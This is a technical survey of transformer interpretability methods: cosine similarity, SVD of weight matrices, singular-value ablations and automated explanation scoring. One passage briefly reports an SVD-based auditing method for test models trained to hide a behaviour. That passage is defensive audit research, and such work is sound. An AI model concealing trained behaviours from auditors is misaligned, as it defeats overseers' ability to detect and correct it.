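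Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, prove that this freedom exists in a common type of linear recommender. It depends on regularisation, the penalty that keeps the learned numbers small. If the penalty applies only to the product of the two matrices, any rescaling of the coordinates gives an equally good solution. In one version of the model, a permitted rescaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly 0. If the penalty applies to each matrix separately, the cosines are unique but not necessarily good measures of similarity. Steck and colleagues expect similar or worse problems in deep networks but do not test any.

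Bouhsine (2026) replies in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that the training is at fault. If the model has to keep its vectors at unit length throughout training, rescaling the coordinates would break that constraint, so the scaling is no longer arbitrary. Normalising the vectors after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary scaling has already affected their directions. The proof omits the case where an increase in one coordinate offsets a decrease in another and leaves the length at 1. But this would have to happen for every item at once, which is unlikely with many varied items, so the conclusion holds in ordinary cases.

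In transformers, the extent of the problem depends on where one reads the vectors. Normalisation rules out most rescalings in the residual stream. Yao and colleagues show that queries and keys, the vectors that attention compares to compute its weights, lack this constraint. Attention uses only their dot products, so one can multiply all queries of a head by an invertible matrix $\Lambda$ and all keys by $(\Lambda^{-1})^\top$ without changing the model's output. The cosine between two queries is therefore as arbitrary as the one between the two films. Rotary position encoding, which many recent models apply to queries and keys, restricts $\Lambda$ but doesn't remove the problem.

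Cosines computed after a normalisation layer's learned scales are also partly arbitrary, because one can fold those scales into the next weight matrix. It is safer to read the hidden state before the scales are applied. Cosines between two tokens' MLP activations are partly arbitrary too, because ReLU permits rescaling the neurons. This rescaling doesn't affect the cosine between two value vectors, because it changes only their lengths.

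### What cosine leaves out

Cosine similarity ignores vector length, and whether that matters depends on how the model uses length. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, tested this by changing either the length or the direction of hidden states in eight middle layers of Pythia-410M, moving the vectors the same Euclidean distance in both cases. For a distance of 1, with typical vector lengths of 15 to 25, changing the direction raised the loss by 0.368, while changing the length raised it by 0.009.

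The order was reversed for grammar, where changing a hidden state's length did more damage than changing its direction. Before any change, the model preferred the correct verb form in 89.5% of sentence pairs such as "the dogs run" and "the dogs runs". When each change moved the hidden state a distance of 5, this fell to 87.9% for direction and 69.1% for length. Cosine ignores length, so two hidden states with a cosine of 1 may still lead to different behaviour.

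The results don't support the idea that direction and length have separate roles in general. OPT-1.3B reproduced the effect on the loss, but in TinyLlama, which uses RMSNorm, changing the length did about five times more damage than changing the direction. The two changes also aren't fully comparable, even though they move the vector the same distance. Changing the length moves it along a single line, which mostly alters the outliers in a model that has them. Changing the direction at random spreads the same distance over all the other dimensions, including some along which hidden states normally hardly vary.

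A simple precaution is to report the lengths of the hidden states along with their cosine similarity. Cosine similarity ignores length, so it can't show that two groups with similar directions differ in length by a factor of ten.

### Reporting a similarity

Every similarity should be reported with the baseline for unrelated pairs, because a cosine of 0.8 may be unusually high in one layer and below average in the next. The baseline should come from the same model and layer, after the same corrections. Subtracting the baseline's mean, as Ethayarajh did, helps but doesn't account for its spread. In the running example, a raw cosine of 0.75 is unremarkable because it is only 0.05 above the baseline, and unrelated pairs vary by 0.07. After standardising, a cosine of 0.15 is nearly five standard deviations above the corresponding baseline.

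The unrelated pairs should also resemble the pairs of interest in everything except the relation under study. Timkey and van Schijndel found that pairs of first tokens had an average cosine above 0.99 in most layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, compared with about 0.6 for other tokens, so a baseline that mixes first tokens with others is wrong for both. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) report in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* that cosine in BERT understates the similarity of common words relative to human judgement, so a study of common words should draw its random pairs from common words too.

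Holmström and colleagues recommend reporting the number of components that hold most of the variance along with the average cosine of random pairs. If that number is small, a few directions may control the ranking, which readers can't tell from the average alone. A complete statement might read: "cosine 0.31 after standardising, first positions excluded; 10,000 random pairs matched for frequency had a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.04."

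## Reading feed-forward weights: single value vectors or singular vectors

Weights, unlike hidden states, can be read without running the model on any text. In a feed-forward layer, the matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ determines everything the layer can write to the residual stream, and researchers disagree about how to decompose it. Some read its rows, the value vectors, one neuron at a time, while others compute the SVD of the whole matrix and read its singular vectors. Both approaches produce a list of tokens for each direction, so they can be compared by how well their lists describe what the layer does.

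### Reading one value vector at a time

Geva and colleagues showed in 2022 that the value vector $w_j$ of a neuron $j$ can be interpretable when projected onto the vocabulary. In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022), Dar, Geva and colleagues extended the method to the other weight matrices, working mostly with GPT-2 medium. They chose GPT-2 partly because its output step is a single matrix. BERT applies a small nonlinear network before its output matrix, so the projection is less justified for that model.

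Rotating the residual stream doesn't change the token list, so the vocabulary provides common axes for models whose stored coordinates don't match. Dar and colleagues used it to compare two BERT models trained from different random seeds, and found that each layer of one aligned well with the same layer of the other. They also used the vocabulary to transfer a sentiment classifier's weights from one model to another without further training. In 30% of cases, the resulting classifier reached 70% accuracy on film reviews, compared with 50% for guessing. So the projection preserves some, but far from all, of what the weights do.

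A neuron also has an input vector, the column $k_j$ of $W_{\text{in}}$ whose dot product with the hidden state determines how strongly the neuron fires. Here the projection is less exact. If $W_U^+$ is a right inverse of $W_U$, so that $W_UW_U^+=I$, then

$$xk_j=(xW_U)(W_U^+k_j),$$

and the vocabulary scores of the input vector should be $W_U^+k_j$. Dar and colleagues use $W_U^\top k_j$ instead. People read only the top of the list, and with the usual inverse the top entries represented the vector poorly. They report that the input vector and value vector of the same neuron tend to be similar in vocabulary terms.

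In Gemma-2-2B, a vector's token list predicts almost nothing about how adding the vector changes the output if the vector comes from the first few layers. Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, added a direction to the residual stream right after a feed-forward block and recorded the change in every logit at the last token, averaged over up to eight texts. They then computed the rank correlation between these changes and the direction's vocabulary projection. The average correlation was between about −0.03 and 0.07 in layers 0 to 5, between 0.35 and 0.69 in layers 18 to 24, and 0.91 in the last of the model's 26 layers, where only the final normalisation remains. Their directions were singular vectors of blocks of the weight matrix, but the same problem applies to value vectors, since later layers receive both through the residual stream.

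### What a singular vector is made of

The singular vectors $v_i$ in $W_{\text{out}}=USV^\top$ have the same length as a hidden state, so one can project them onto the vocabulary just like value vectors. Multiplying the equation by $U^\top$ gives

$$v_i^\top=\frac1{s_i}\sum_j U_{ji}\,w_j.$$

Each singular vector is a weighted sum of value vectors, and $U_{ji}$ is the weight of neuron $j$. GPT-2 medium has 4,096 neurons per layer. If the weights look like a random unit vector, a typical weight has magnitude about 0.016, and well over a thousand neurons contribute appreciably. If one value vector is much longer than the rest and nearly orthogonal to them, it becomes a singular vector almost unchanged. The largest entries of column $u_i$ distinguish these cases, so it makes sense to print them next to the token list.

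Suppose a layer has two neurons, one with a value vector $w_1$ that promotes weekdays and the other with a value vector $w_2$ that promotes months. Both vectors have length 1, and their cosine is 0.5 because weekdays and months are both time words. The unit singular vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ then point along $w_1+w_2$ and $w_1-w_2$, with singular values of about 1.22 and 0.71. Projecting $w_1+w_2$ gives a list of time words, and projecting $w_1-w_2$ gives a list with weekdays at the top and months at the bottom. Both lists are readable, but when the weekday neuron fires alone with activation 1, the layer writes $0.87v_1+0.5v_2$, so the output of one neuron looks like two directions acting together.

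Both ends of a singular vector's list are worth reading because its coefficient can be negative. A ReLU neuron can only add positive multiples of its value vector, but in this example the coefficient of $v_2$ is negative whenever the month neuron is more active than the other.

Neurons are easier to use than singular vectors for following a computation through the layer. The input vector $k_j$ determines the activation of neuron $j$, and that activation multiplies $w_j$. The singular vectors of $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ don't pair up like this. A singular direction of $W_{\text{in}}$ produces a pattern across many neurons, the nonlinearity changes each neuron's value separately, and the result generally has components along many singular directions of $W_{\text{out}}$.

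Another difficulty is that the model's function doesn't fully determine the singular vectors. ReLU permits rescaling the neurons, which changes the lengths of their value vectors but not the order of their token lists. Gated MLPs permit it too, because one of the two factors in each activation is linear in $x$. The SVD, however, gives more weight to longer rows. In the two-neuron example, making the weekday vector ten times longer, and that neuron's input vector ten times shorter, turns the first singular vector until it is almost parallel to the weekday vector, although the model behaves exactly as before. Multiplying each value vector by its neuron's root-mean-square activation before computing the SVD would remove the ambiguity, but then one needs text again. (GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, for which the rescaling works only approximately.)

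Singular vectors can still be useful, because later layers receive only the sum of the neurons' outputs, with no record of which neurons produced it. If those layers respond to "a time word is coming" but not to the difference between weekdays and months, $v_1$ describes the layer's effect better than either neuron does. This has to be tested empirically, since a token list doesn't show how later layers respond.

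### Millidge and Black's study of GPT-2

Much of the interest in singular vectors goes back to *The singular value decompositions of transformer weight matrices are highly interpretable*, which Beren Millidge and Sid Black of Conjecture published in 2022. They computed the SVD of the feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 models, and of the product of the matrices that produce each attention head's output. They then projected the singular vectors onto the vocabulary and read the top tokens.

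In layer 22 of GPT-2 medium, they found one head with separate singular vectors for writing, recordings, journals and newspapers, and social media. Another head in the same layer had vectors for frost, water, animals and the undead, and one with fire at one end and ice at the other. They also showed a head whose vectors mostly made no sense. They estimated that about 70% to 80% of the top 50 singular vectors in the later layers were highly interpretable.

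The counts behind this estimate come from two rounds of labelling. In the first, Millidge and Black judged 960 directions by hand, which took about six hours. They accepted a direction if roughly 70% to 80% of its top tokens fitted one theme, and rejected it if the tokens clearly mixed several. In the second, GPT-3 proposed a theme for each direction's top tokens and then, with a different prompt, checked the proposal. A direction counted as interpretable in this round only if both steps agreed.

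| | Labels by hand | Labels by GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 small, medium and large |
| Matrices | $W_{\text{in}}$ | $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ |
| Directions per matrix | 40 | 30 |
| From early to late layers | Almost steady rise | Noisy rise, often from 40–50% to 80–90% |
| First singular vector | Usually uninterpretable | About as good as the others |
| Later singular vectors | Decline | Stay at about 70–80% |

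In both rounds, interpretability rose with depth. In GPT-2 medium, most vectors were uninterpretable up to about the fifth layer. Vectors also became harder to read as their singular values decreased. Attention-head vectors often degraded after about the 30th, and feed-forward vectors by about the 100th, though this is an impression, since neither round went past the 40th.

The manual and GPT-3 rounds disagree about the first singular vector, which Millidge and Black call a major inconsistency. By hand, they found that it almost always listed the most frequent tokens at one end and the least frequent at the other. Mu and Viswanath found much the same in the leading components of word vectors. But GPT-3 gave first singular vectors a theme as often as any other. The prompt may be responsible, because one of its worked examples labels a list of very common tokens, such as "the", "and" and "of",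 as mostly prepositions. The first singular vector produces similar lists, so the example would have encouraged GPT-3 to find a theme in them. This doesn't explain why the GPT-3 labels showed no decline towards the thirtieth direction. Millidge and Black suspected a general bias towards finding themes, which the checking step only partly corrected.

More fundamentally, the hand labels are of limited use for a comparison with value vectors because they concern the singular vectors of $W_{\text{in}}$, which describe what the layer reads, while value vectors are rows of $W_{\text{out}}$. Millidge and Black thought that $W_{\text{out}}$ had fewer very clear directions than $W_{\text{in}}$ in GPT-2 medium. The labellers also knew what they were labelling and worked at about three directions a minute.

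Millidge and Black argued that neurons are the wrong unit of analysis. They ran the code behind published examples of readable value vectors and called the headline results "quite cherrypicked", since most neurons appeared to mix unrelated tokens. This is plausible, since Elhage and colleagues found few neurons easy to interpret in blinded trials, though those trials used text that activated the neuron rather than its value vector. But Millidge and Black give no count for value vectors, so we can't compare their impression of these with the percentage for singular vectors, even if that impression is right.

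[Davis Brown], who worked on a similar study of image models, reported that the singular directions were "at times more interpretable than neurons", a milder version of the same opinion. The top direction was again systematically less interpretable, and in one network it tended to encode a fur or hair texture common to many classes.

### Finding and deleting singular vectors

Millidge and Black also tried using the vectors to search for topics. They embedded a set of related words and looked for singular vectors whose cosine with the result was above 0.15. Words about fire led to the fire vector and to vectors for ice and rain, which had strong negative cosines. In the 1,024 dimensions of GPT-2 medium, 0.15 is almost five times the standard deviation for random directions, but embeddings tend to share a direction, so the true baseline may be higher. The search was also lossy, since even a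 query made from a vector's own top tokens had a cosine of only about 0.5 with that vector.

To delete a singular vector from a matrix $M$, one subtracts its term from the sum,

$$\hat M=M-s_iu_iv_i^\top,$$

which leaves all the other terms as they were. Millidge and Black did this to the fire vector of a head in layer 22, then gave the model a prompt that strongly suggested the word "fire". The log-probability of "fire" fell much more than when they deleted other singular vectors of the head. Deleting the ice vector raised it.

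This shows that the later layers don't undo the vector's effect, but layer 22 is close to the end of a 24-layer model. A vector chosen because "fire" tops its list should also mostly affect "fire", as would a value vector or a random combination that happened to promote that token. Millidge and Black found that deletions in one matrix rarely changed the model's overall behavior, because the processing is spread over many layers.

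### A stricter control

To check whether the themes were accidental, Millidge and Black applied the same procedure to matrices of random Gaussian numbers and found no themes. So the unembedding matrix doesn't make every direction look meaningful. But the test doesn't show whether the singular vectors are especially meaningful or whether most combinations of this layer's value vectors would look as good.

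A stricter control is a random-rotation control applied to the neurons. Draw a vector $a$ of 4,096 independent normal numbers and compute

$$aW_{\text{out}}=\sum_i s_i\,(a\cdot u_i)\,v_i^\top.$$

This is a random mixture of the same value vectors. On average, a share $s_i^2/\sum_k s_k^2$ of its squared length lies along $v_i$, so it stays mostly within the directions the layer writes to most strongly. A matrix of random numbers would not have this structure. One would then shuffle the token lists of the mixtures, singular vectors and value vectors together, and have someone label them all by the same rule without knowing which is which.

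A narrower version replaces the top 50 singular vectors with 50 random orthogonal combinations of them, which span the same space. If the two sets' lists were equally readable, the SVD would have found an interesting subspace, but the particular axes within it would mean little. This is plausible where singular values are close together, because noise then mixes the vectors.

Nobody seems to have published either control, although running them would take an afternoon. The singular vectors would probably do better than the random mixtures. If fire and dogs have separate singular vectors, a mixture of the two should yield words about both and so fail the hand-labelling rule. The comparison with value vectors is harder to predict.

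Manvi and Tajreen come closest to a direct comparison, but they measure something else. For each direction, they calculate the average share of the squared length of the block's output that lies along it, minus the share for a random direction. They compare the longest value vectors, the singular vectors of the whole matrix, random directions, and the singular vectors of blocks of 512 neurons, which they call tiled SVD. In the feed-forward layers they list, except the last, the average share was 0.107 to 0.172 for the tiled vectors, 0.012 to 0.016 for the whole-matrix vectors and 0.001 to 0.018 for the value vectors.

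Tiling's large advantage comes at least partly from counting the same direction repeatedly. With the default settings, Gemma's 9,216 neurons form 18 blocks, and two vectors from each make 36. The 36 whole-matrix vectors are orthogonal, so their shares can't add up to more than 1 and their average can't exceed 0.028. The tiled vectors average 0.122 at layer 12, which would add up to 4.4, and this is only possible if vectors from different blocks point in similar directions. A fairer test would measure how much of the output each set of 36 explains together, but Manvi and Tajreen report that only for tiled vectors.

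Even between value vectors and whole-matrix singular vectors, the measure gives little basis for choosing. The value vectors did slightly better in layer 12 (0.018 against 0.015) but worse in the other listed layers. Manvi and Tajreen chose the value vectors by length, and a long value vector whose neuron seldom fires contributes little to the average. Squared length also includes any constant part of the output. Manvi and Tajreen say the measure doesn't capture meaning, and their baseline uses random directions, so it is no substitute for random mixtures of value vectors.

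### Why attention heads are a better case for the SVD

Inside an attention head, the argument for neurons disappears. A head multiplies the hidden states by $W_V$, averages the results over tokens and multiplies by $W_O$, with no nonlinearity acting on individual coordinates in between. For any invertible matrix $B$,

$$(W_VB)(B^{-1}W_O)=W_VW_O,$$

so one can change the head's inner coordinates at will without changing what it does. The SVD of the product $W_VW_O$ doesn't depend on $B$. Its left singular vectors are directions that the head reads from the residual stream, and each is paired with a right singular vector that the head writes to. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) uses this reading for CLIP, a model that connects images with text.

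Dar and colleagues instead read the stored coordinates of each head, which they call subheads, and report that a subhead's input and output vectors tend to be related. This is weaker evidence for the stored axes than it looks, because the dot products of the pairs sum to the trace of $W_VW_O$, which is the same for every $B$. So a head that mostly copies its input will have related pairs on average in any coordinates.

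Several studies have used singular vectors to follow information from head to head. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, describe *Talking Heads* (2024) as showing that heads communicate through specific singular directions of the residual stream. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) looks at the attention scores of GPT-2 on actual inputs. One can write the score between tokens with hidden states $x$ and $y$ as a sum over singular directions,

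$$xW_{QK}\,y^\top=\sum_i s_i\,(x\cdot u_i)(v_i\cdot y),$$

where $W_{QK}$ is the product of the head's query and key matrices. In a suitable basis, a few terms typically account for the score. From these terms the paper builds a graph of which heads influence which, and reports that its edges generally mark paths with a causal effect on the task.

Singular vectors are well defined, but they may not correspond to features. They are orthogonal, and a head in GPT-2 has at most 64 of them, while its features may overlap or number more than 64. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) wrote that studies had assumed this correspondence without sound justification, and set out to explain why and when it holds.

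### Keeping a few singular directions for a task

Ahmad and colleagues went on to ask how many singular directions GPT-2 Small needs for a particular task. They computed the SVD of every head's query-key and value-output products and of both feed-forward matrices, with the biases folded in. Each singular direction $i$ received a mask $m_i$ between 0 and 1. The direction's input was then $m_ix+(1-m_i)x_{\text{corrupt}}$, where $x_{\text{corrupt}}$ comes from a slightly altered prompt with a different answer. (The query-key products had no corrupted part.) The weights stayed fixed, and training adjusted only the masks to minimise

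$$\mathrm{KL}\!\left[p\,\|\,p_m\right]+\lambda\sum_i m_i,$$

where $p$ and $p_m$ are the predictions of the full and the masked model. A direction keeps a high mask only if replacing its input would change the prediction.

They used three standard tasks. In indirect object identification, the model reads a sentence such as "Jerry and Mary went to the school. Mary gave a raspberry to" and should continue with "Jerry". In the other two, the model should give a number greater than the one in the text, or the pronoun that fits a name.

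| Task | Directions removed | KL divergence | Accuracy, full and masked | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.79 and 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Greater than | 95.2% | 0.23 | not given | 0.33 |
| Pronoun | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.77 and 0.75 | 0.86 |

The pronoun result is good, but the indirect-object task loses nine points of accuracy, and an exact match of 0.33 for numbers is hard to reconcile with the statement that pruning has minimal impact. Keeping 9% of the singular directions is also less compact than it sounds, because GPT-2 Small has about 37,000 of these kinds, so more than 3,000 remain for one type of sentence.

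The learned masks did better than keeping the largest singular values or a random selection, so a direction's singular value is a poor guide to its role in a task. This result is not evidence for singular vectors over neurons, because masks trained on a task should beat an untrained selection in any set of axes. Comparing the axes would require training masks with the same budget on individual neurons or on randomly rotated directions, and the paper's main comparisons include neither.

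Ahmad and colleagues examined individual directions for one head that earlier work had found important in the indirect-object task. The seventh direction separated names (3.52 on average) from action words such as "went" and "gave" (−4.44). The 28th also responded to names, often more strongly at first mention. In one sentence, its response was 5.22 for the first "Kevin" and 2.07 for the second. The first direction responded to the first token of any text 20 to 25 times more strongly than to the others, probably because that token has an unusual hidden state. These descriptions of what the head reads are plausible, but they come from directions that already had high masks, on sentences that contain little besides names, actions and function words.

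In the pronoun task, the team also found directions that promote "he" or "she", and flipped every prediction by changing a single coefficient along them. As with the fire vector, the directions were known to affect these tokens, so the experiment shows that changing them can control the prediction, but it doesn't show that the model normally makes the choice there. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that the causal role of each direction remains open and that they tested only one small model.

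*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (Xue and Andrzejak, 2026) focuses on the feed-forward layers of the GPT-2 family. It calls each pair of singular vectors a detector-effector unit, in which one vector detects an input pattern and controls how strongly the layer writes the other. It then estimates how much each unit contributes directly to a prediction. The paper reports that the method finds the dominant pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that train a separate model, such as SAEs.

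Speed is a real advantage, since an SVD of such a matrix takes seconds. The other claimed advantage, fidelity to the original weights, isn't specific to singular vectors. The decomposition $W=\sum_i (Wr_i)r_i^\top$ holds exactly for any orthonormal basis $r_i$, even a random one. The neurons also reproduce the weights exactly.

### Small singular values

Nearly everyone who reads singular vectors starts with those that have the largest singular values, assuming the rest matter less. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, tested this assumption in BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B. They compared the singular values of each weight matrix with those expected from a matrix of independent random numbers. The Marchenko–Pastur law predicts the range of a random matrix's singular values, which is about 32 to 96 for a matrix with 4,096 rows, 1,024 columns and entries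 with a standard deviation of 1. Singular values inside the predicted range look like leftovers of the random starting weights, while those outside it suggest learning.

Staats and colleagues then measured how well a matrix's input-side singular vectors match the principal components of its inputs. For $W_{\text{in}}$, the inputs are normalised hidden states, so this compares the axes of the weights with the axes of the data. For each singular vector, they recorded the highest cosine with any principal component. In layer 10 of BERT, this cosine exceeded 0.5 for the largest and smallest singular values of $W_{\text{in}}$ and was considerably lower in between. With 768 random directions in 768 dimensions, the highest cosine would be a little over 0.1.

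Singular vectors matched principal components only in parts of some matrices, and the match varied by model. In layer 10 of Pythia and Llama, the query, key and value matrices had large outlying singular values whose vectors matched principal components, while the attention output matrix had neither outliers nor a match. Pythia's feed-forward matrices had matches at both the largest and smallest singular values, but Llama's $W_{\text{out}}$ had hardly any at the smallest.

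A direction with a small singular value can still be important if the inputs vary a lot along it, because a direction with singular value $s_i$ and input variance $\lambda_i$ contributes $s_i^2\lambda_i$ to the variance of the output. Training might even produce a small singular value because it dampens a direction in which the hidden states are very large, such as an outlier coordinate. That could explain some of the matches among the small singular values, though Staats and colleagues didn't test for it.

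To test whether the model needs these directions, they sorted the singular values of each matrix in Pythia into ten equal groups, set one group to zero in all matrices of one type, and measured the increase in perplexity. Removing the largest tenth always raised perplexity a lot. In $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$, removing the smallest tenth raised it more than removing groups from the middle. The directions with the smallest singular values began to align late in Pythia's training, whereas those with the largest had begun to align within 1,000 updates.

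Millidge and Black suggested that the decline they saw after the first hundred or so vectors might occur because the network doesn't use the later directions much, or because vocabulary projection fails to capture what they do. Pythia depends on its smallest singular values, which favours the second explanation, at least for the far end of the spectrum, although Millidge and Black studied a different model.

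Fine-tuning, further training on a specific task, made the small singular values even more important. Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest singular values before fine-tuning hardly affected the final accuracy, but removing them afterwards reduced it sharply. This may explain why one earlier study, which fine-tuned its models before the removal, found small singular values essential, while another, which did not, found that models improved without them. In the final version of *Small Singular Values Matter*, the smallest tenth of the singular values is sometimes the third most influential group after fine-tuning.

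One can also apply the SVD to the change that fine-tuning makes, $\Delta W=W_{\text{after}}-W_{\text{before}}$. Dar and colleagues had earlier fine-tuned GPT-2 on film reviews, projected the weight changes onto the vocabulary, and obtained words that express opinions about films. A post titled *svd on weight differences for model auditing* reduces each $\Delta W$ to its first singular component, $s_1u_1v_1^\top$, to investigate models that may hide a behaviour. On the AuditBench collection of test models, the method succeeded 85% to 98% of the time when the models had learned the behaviour from synthetic documents, but only 18% to 38% of the time, close to the baseline, when they had learned it from transcripts of conversations. The post suggests that the geometry of the fine-tuning update causes the gap. If so, a single singular direction can summarise some kinds of training but not others.

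## Scoring how well an axis can be explained

To decide whether an axis means something, a person usually reads tokens or example texts and looks for a theme. This is slow, and the reader often knows which method produced the axis, as Millidge and Black did when they labelled singular vectors. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI automated the job with language models, using a procedure that scores each axis numerically. It works equally well for a neuron, a stored coordinate, a principal component or an SAE feature, because it needs only one value per token. This makes the score convenient for comparing bases, but a score can be high for reasons that have little to do with the explanation.

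### From activations to a score

The activation of a direction $v$ at a token with hidden state $x$ is the dot product $x\cdot v$. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used the following version of the procedure:

1. Take a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text. Record the direction's activation at every token and rescale it to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
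2. Select the 20 fragments with the highest activation.
3. Show five of these to GPT-4, with the activations, and ask for an explanation of what the direction responds to.
4. Give GPT-3.5 the explanation and ten new fragments, five of them highly activating and five random, and ask it to predict the activation at each token.
5. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and true activations over all 640 tokens.

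The first five learned features in one layer scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The explanation that scored 0.55 was "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'".

The score depends on the two language models as well as on the direction. In preliminary results from the same project, one feature was active on the currency symbol of each price in a 14-token passage, at 5.5 for pounds, 3.7 for euros and 4.9 for dollars. GPT-4 described it as the dollar sign. Taken literally, that explanation predicts only one of the three activations and gives a correlation of 0.55 on this passage, while "currency symbols" would give 0.98.

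Predicting the activation on every token takes a lot of compute, so newer pipelines often use yes-or-no questions. In detection, a language model judge reads the explanation and predicts which texts activate the feature. In fuzzing, the judge decides whether the marked tokens in a text fit the explanation. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, uses a version of detection with 14 texts per feature, 10 of them random. If none of the random texts activates the feature, a judge that always answers "no" is right 71% of the time.

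Yes-or-no questions suit SAE features, which are zero on most tokens. A stored coordinate or a principal component is almost never exactly zero, so one has to choose a threshold above which it counts as active, and the score depends on that threshold.

### The 2023 comparison of bases

Cunningham and colleagues compared learned SAE features with the stored axes, random directions, principal components and the axes found by independent component analysis (ICA). Most of the work used Pythia-70M, a very small model by current standards, with a residual stream of width 512 and 2,048 neurons per layer.

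In preliminary results for one MLP layer, the learned features scored higher than neurons and random directions. About the first 30 of the 2,048 principal components were highly interpretable, but later ones did no better than neurons. Neither PCA nor ICA beat the neurons overall.

If anything, the sampling favored PCA. The team scored between 40 and 150 directions per basis, and for PCA they took the ones with the greatest variance. Thirty easily explained components would make up a fifth of a sample of 150 but only 1.5% of all 2,048. Neurons come in no particular order, so taking the first 150 is as good as choosing at random. The results support reading the leading components, but they give no reason to prefer the full set of components to the neurons.

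Samples of this size also give noisy averages. The five scores quoted above have a standard deviation of 0.28. If that is typical, the average score for 40 directions is uncertain by about 0.09 either way, and the average for 150 by about 0.045.

SAE features also have a learned threshold that sets weak activations to zero, which might make them easier to explain regardless of their direction. The team tested this by adding thresholds to neurons and random directions, which raised their scores slightly at most. Without thresholds, the learned features still beat neurons and random directions on the usual mix of fragments, but their explanations became almost useless for predicting activations in random fragments. The final paper concludes that thresholds don't explain the features' advantage. Thresholds still affect scores enough that a comparison should apply them to all bases or to none.

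The final paper concentrates on the residual stream, with 150 directions per basis. The learned features scored far higher than the other bases in early layers, but about the same as ICA in layer 4 and hardly better than any of the others in the last layer. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that features in later layers may be more complex, or easier to explain by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 was not given. Dictionaries with fewer directions than the stream has dimensions also scored well, so the advantage does not depend on having more directions than an orthogonal basis can.

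### How mixed fragments inflated the scores of coordinates

Surprisingly, in a preliminary result for layer 2 of the residual stream, the stored coordinates scored clearly higher than random directions and about as high as the learned features. But when the team scored the highly activating fragments and the random fragments separately, the learned features scored higher on both.

The mix of fragments caused the reversal. Some coordinates stay high throughout a passage, such as one that consists largely of numbers. The judge can use an explanation like "numeric values, sequences, and lists" to identify the fragments with high activations, even if it can't tell which tokens within them have high activations. Half of the test fragments are among those with the direction's strongest activations, so predicting the overall level of each fragment is enough for a high correlation.

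Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, gives a formula that separates the two contributions:

$$r = r_b\sqrt{B\hat B} + r_w\sqrt{(1-B)(1-\hat B)}.$$

Here $r$ is the usual score. $r_w$ is the correlation within texts, after subtracting each text's average from its activations and predictions, and $r_b$ is the correlation between the text averages. $B$ is the share of the true activations' variance that lies between texts, and $\hat B$ is the same share for the predictions.

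Suppose a coordinate averages 2 in the five top fragments and 0 in the five random ones, with a standard deviation of 1 within each fragment. Half of the variance then lies between fragments, so $B=0.5$. A judge that predicts 1 for every token in a top fragment and 0 for every other token has $r_b=\hat B=1$ and scores $\sqrt{0.5}\approx0.71$, without distinguishing any two tokens in the same fragment. If a feature instead had the same average in every fragment, an explanation that predicts individual tokens with $r_w=0.6$ would score only 0.6.

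The procedure puts learned features at a further disadvantage by accepting a random fragment only if the activation varies within it. This rule excludes almost no fragments for a coordinate, but it excludes most fragments for a feature with a threshold, because the feature is inactive in them. The random fragments that remain for such a feature all contain some activity, which makes them harder to tell from the top fragments.

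In the final paper, however, Cunningham and colleagues report that the residual stream's stored axes were no more interpretable than random directions. They were discussing scores on random fragments alone, where differences between whole passages count for less, so the two results may be compatible. Some axes may track the kind of passage and still be no better than random directions at picking out tokens. This would also fit the very small advantage that de Varda and colleagues later measured for stored axes.

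Random fragments alone often miss rare features. A feature active on one token in 10,000 has only about a 3% chance of appearing in 320 randomly chosen tokens. Cunningham and colleagues therefore use the mix when samples are small, although they prefer random fragments in principle.

The same problem affects OpenAI's published scores for neurons. On 400 neurons of GPT-2 XL, Chen found an average score of 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. The files list each neuron's five most strongly activating texts first. A rule that doesn't use the explanation and just predicts activity throughout those five texts scored 0.227. Chen chose this rule after looking at the data, so 0.227 is somewhat optimistic, but a score of 0.2 on such files is still weak evidence that an explanation is right.

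### Linguistic concepts instead of written explanations

Another approach avoids the language models by starting with a known concept and finding the axis that tracks it best. Kearney (2023) did this in an MIT master's thesis, *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models*, for 12 properties of tokens, such as whether the token is a plural noun, an adverb or a repeat of an earlier token. Each property had 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative examples from the Brown corpus, matched for token and position where possible. For each direction, Kearney used half of the examples to find the threshold that best separated positives from negatives, and the other half to measure accuracy. The score for each set of directions was the accuracy of its best direction.

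The sets include vectors from both sides of the debate about feed-forward weights: the neurons' input and value vectors, and the singular vectors of the two matrices that hold them. They also include the stored coordinates and the singular vectors of the hidden states, which are principal components computed without centring. The table gives accuracies for the residual stream after the attention block of layer 5. Guessing would score 0.50.

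| Directions | Repeated token | Third-to-last token of the sentence | Second-to-last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input vectors of neurons | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Value vectors | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Singular vectors of $W_{\text{in}}$ | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Singular vectors of $W_{\text{out}}$ | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Stored coordinates | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Singular vectors of the hidden states | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

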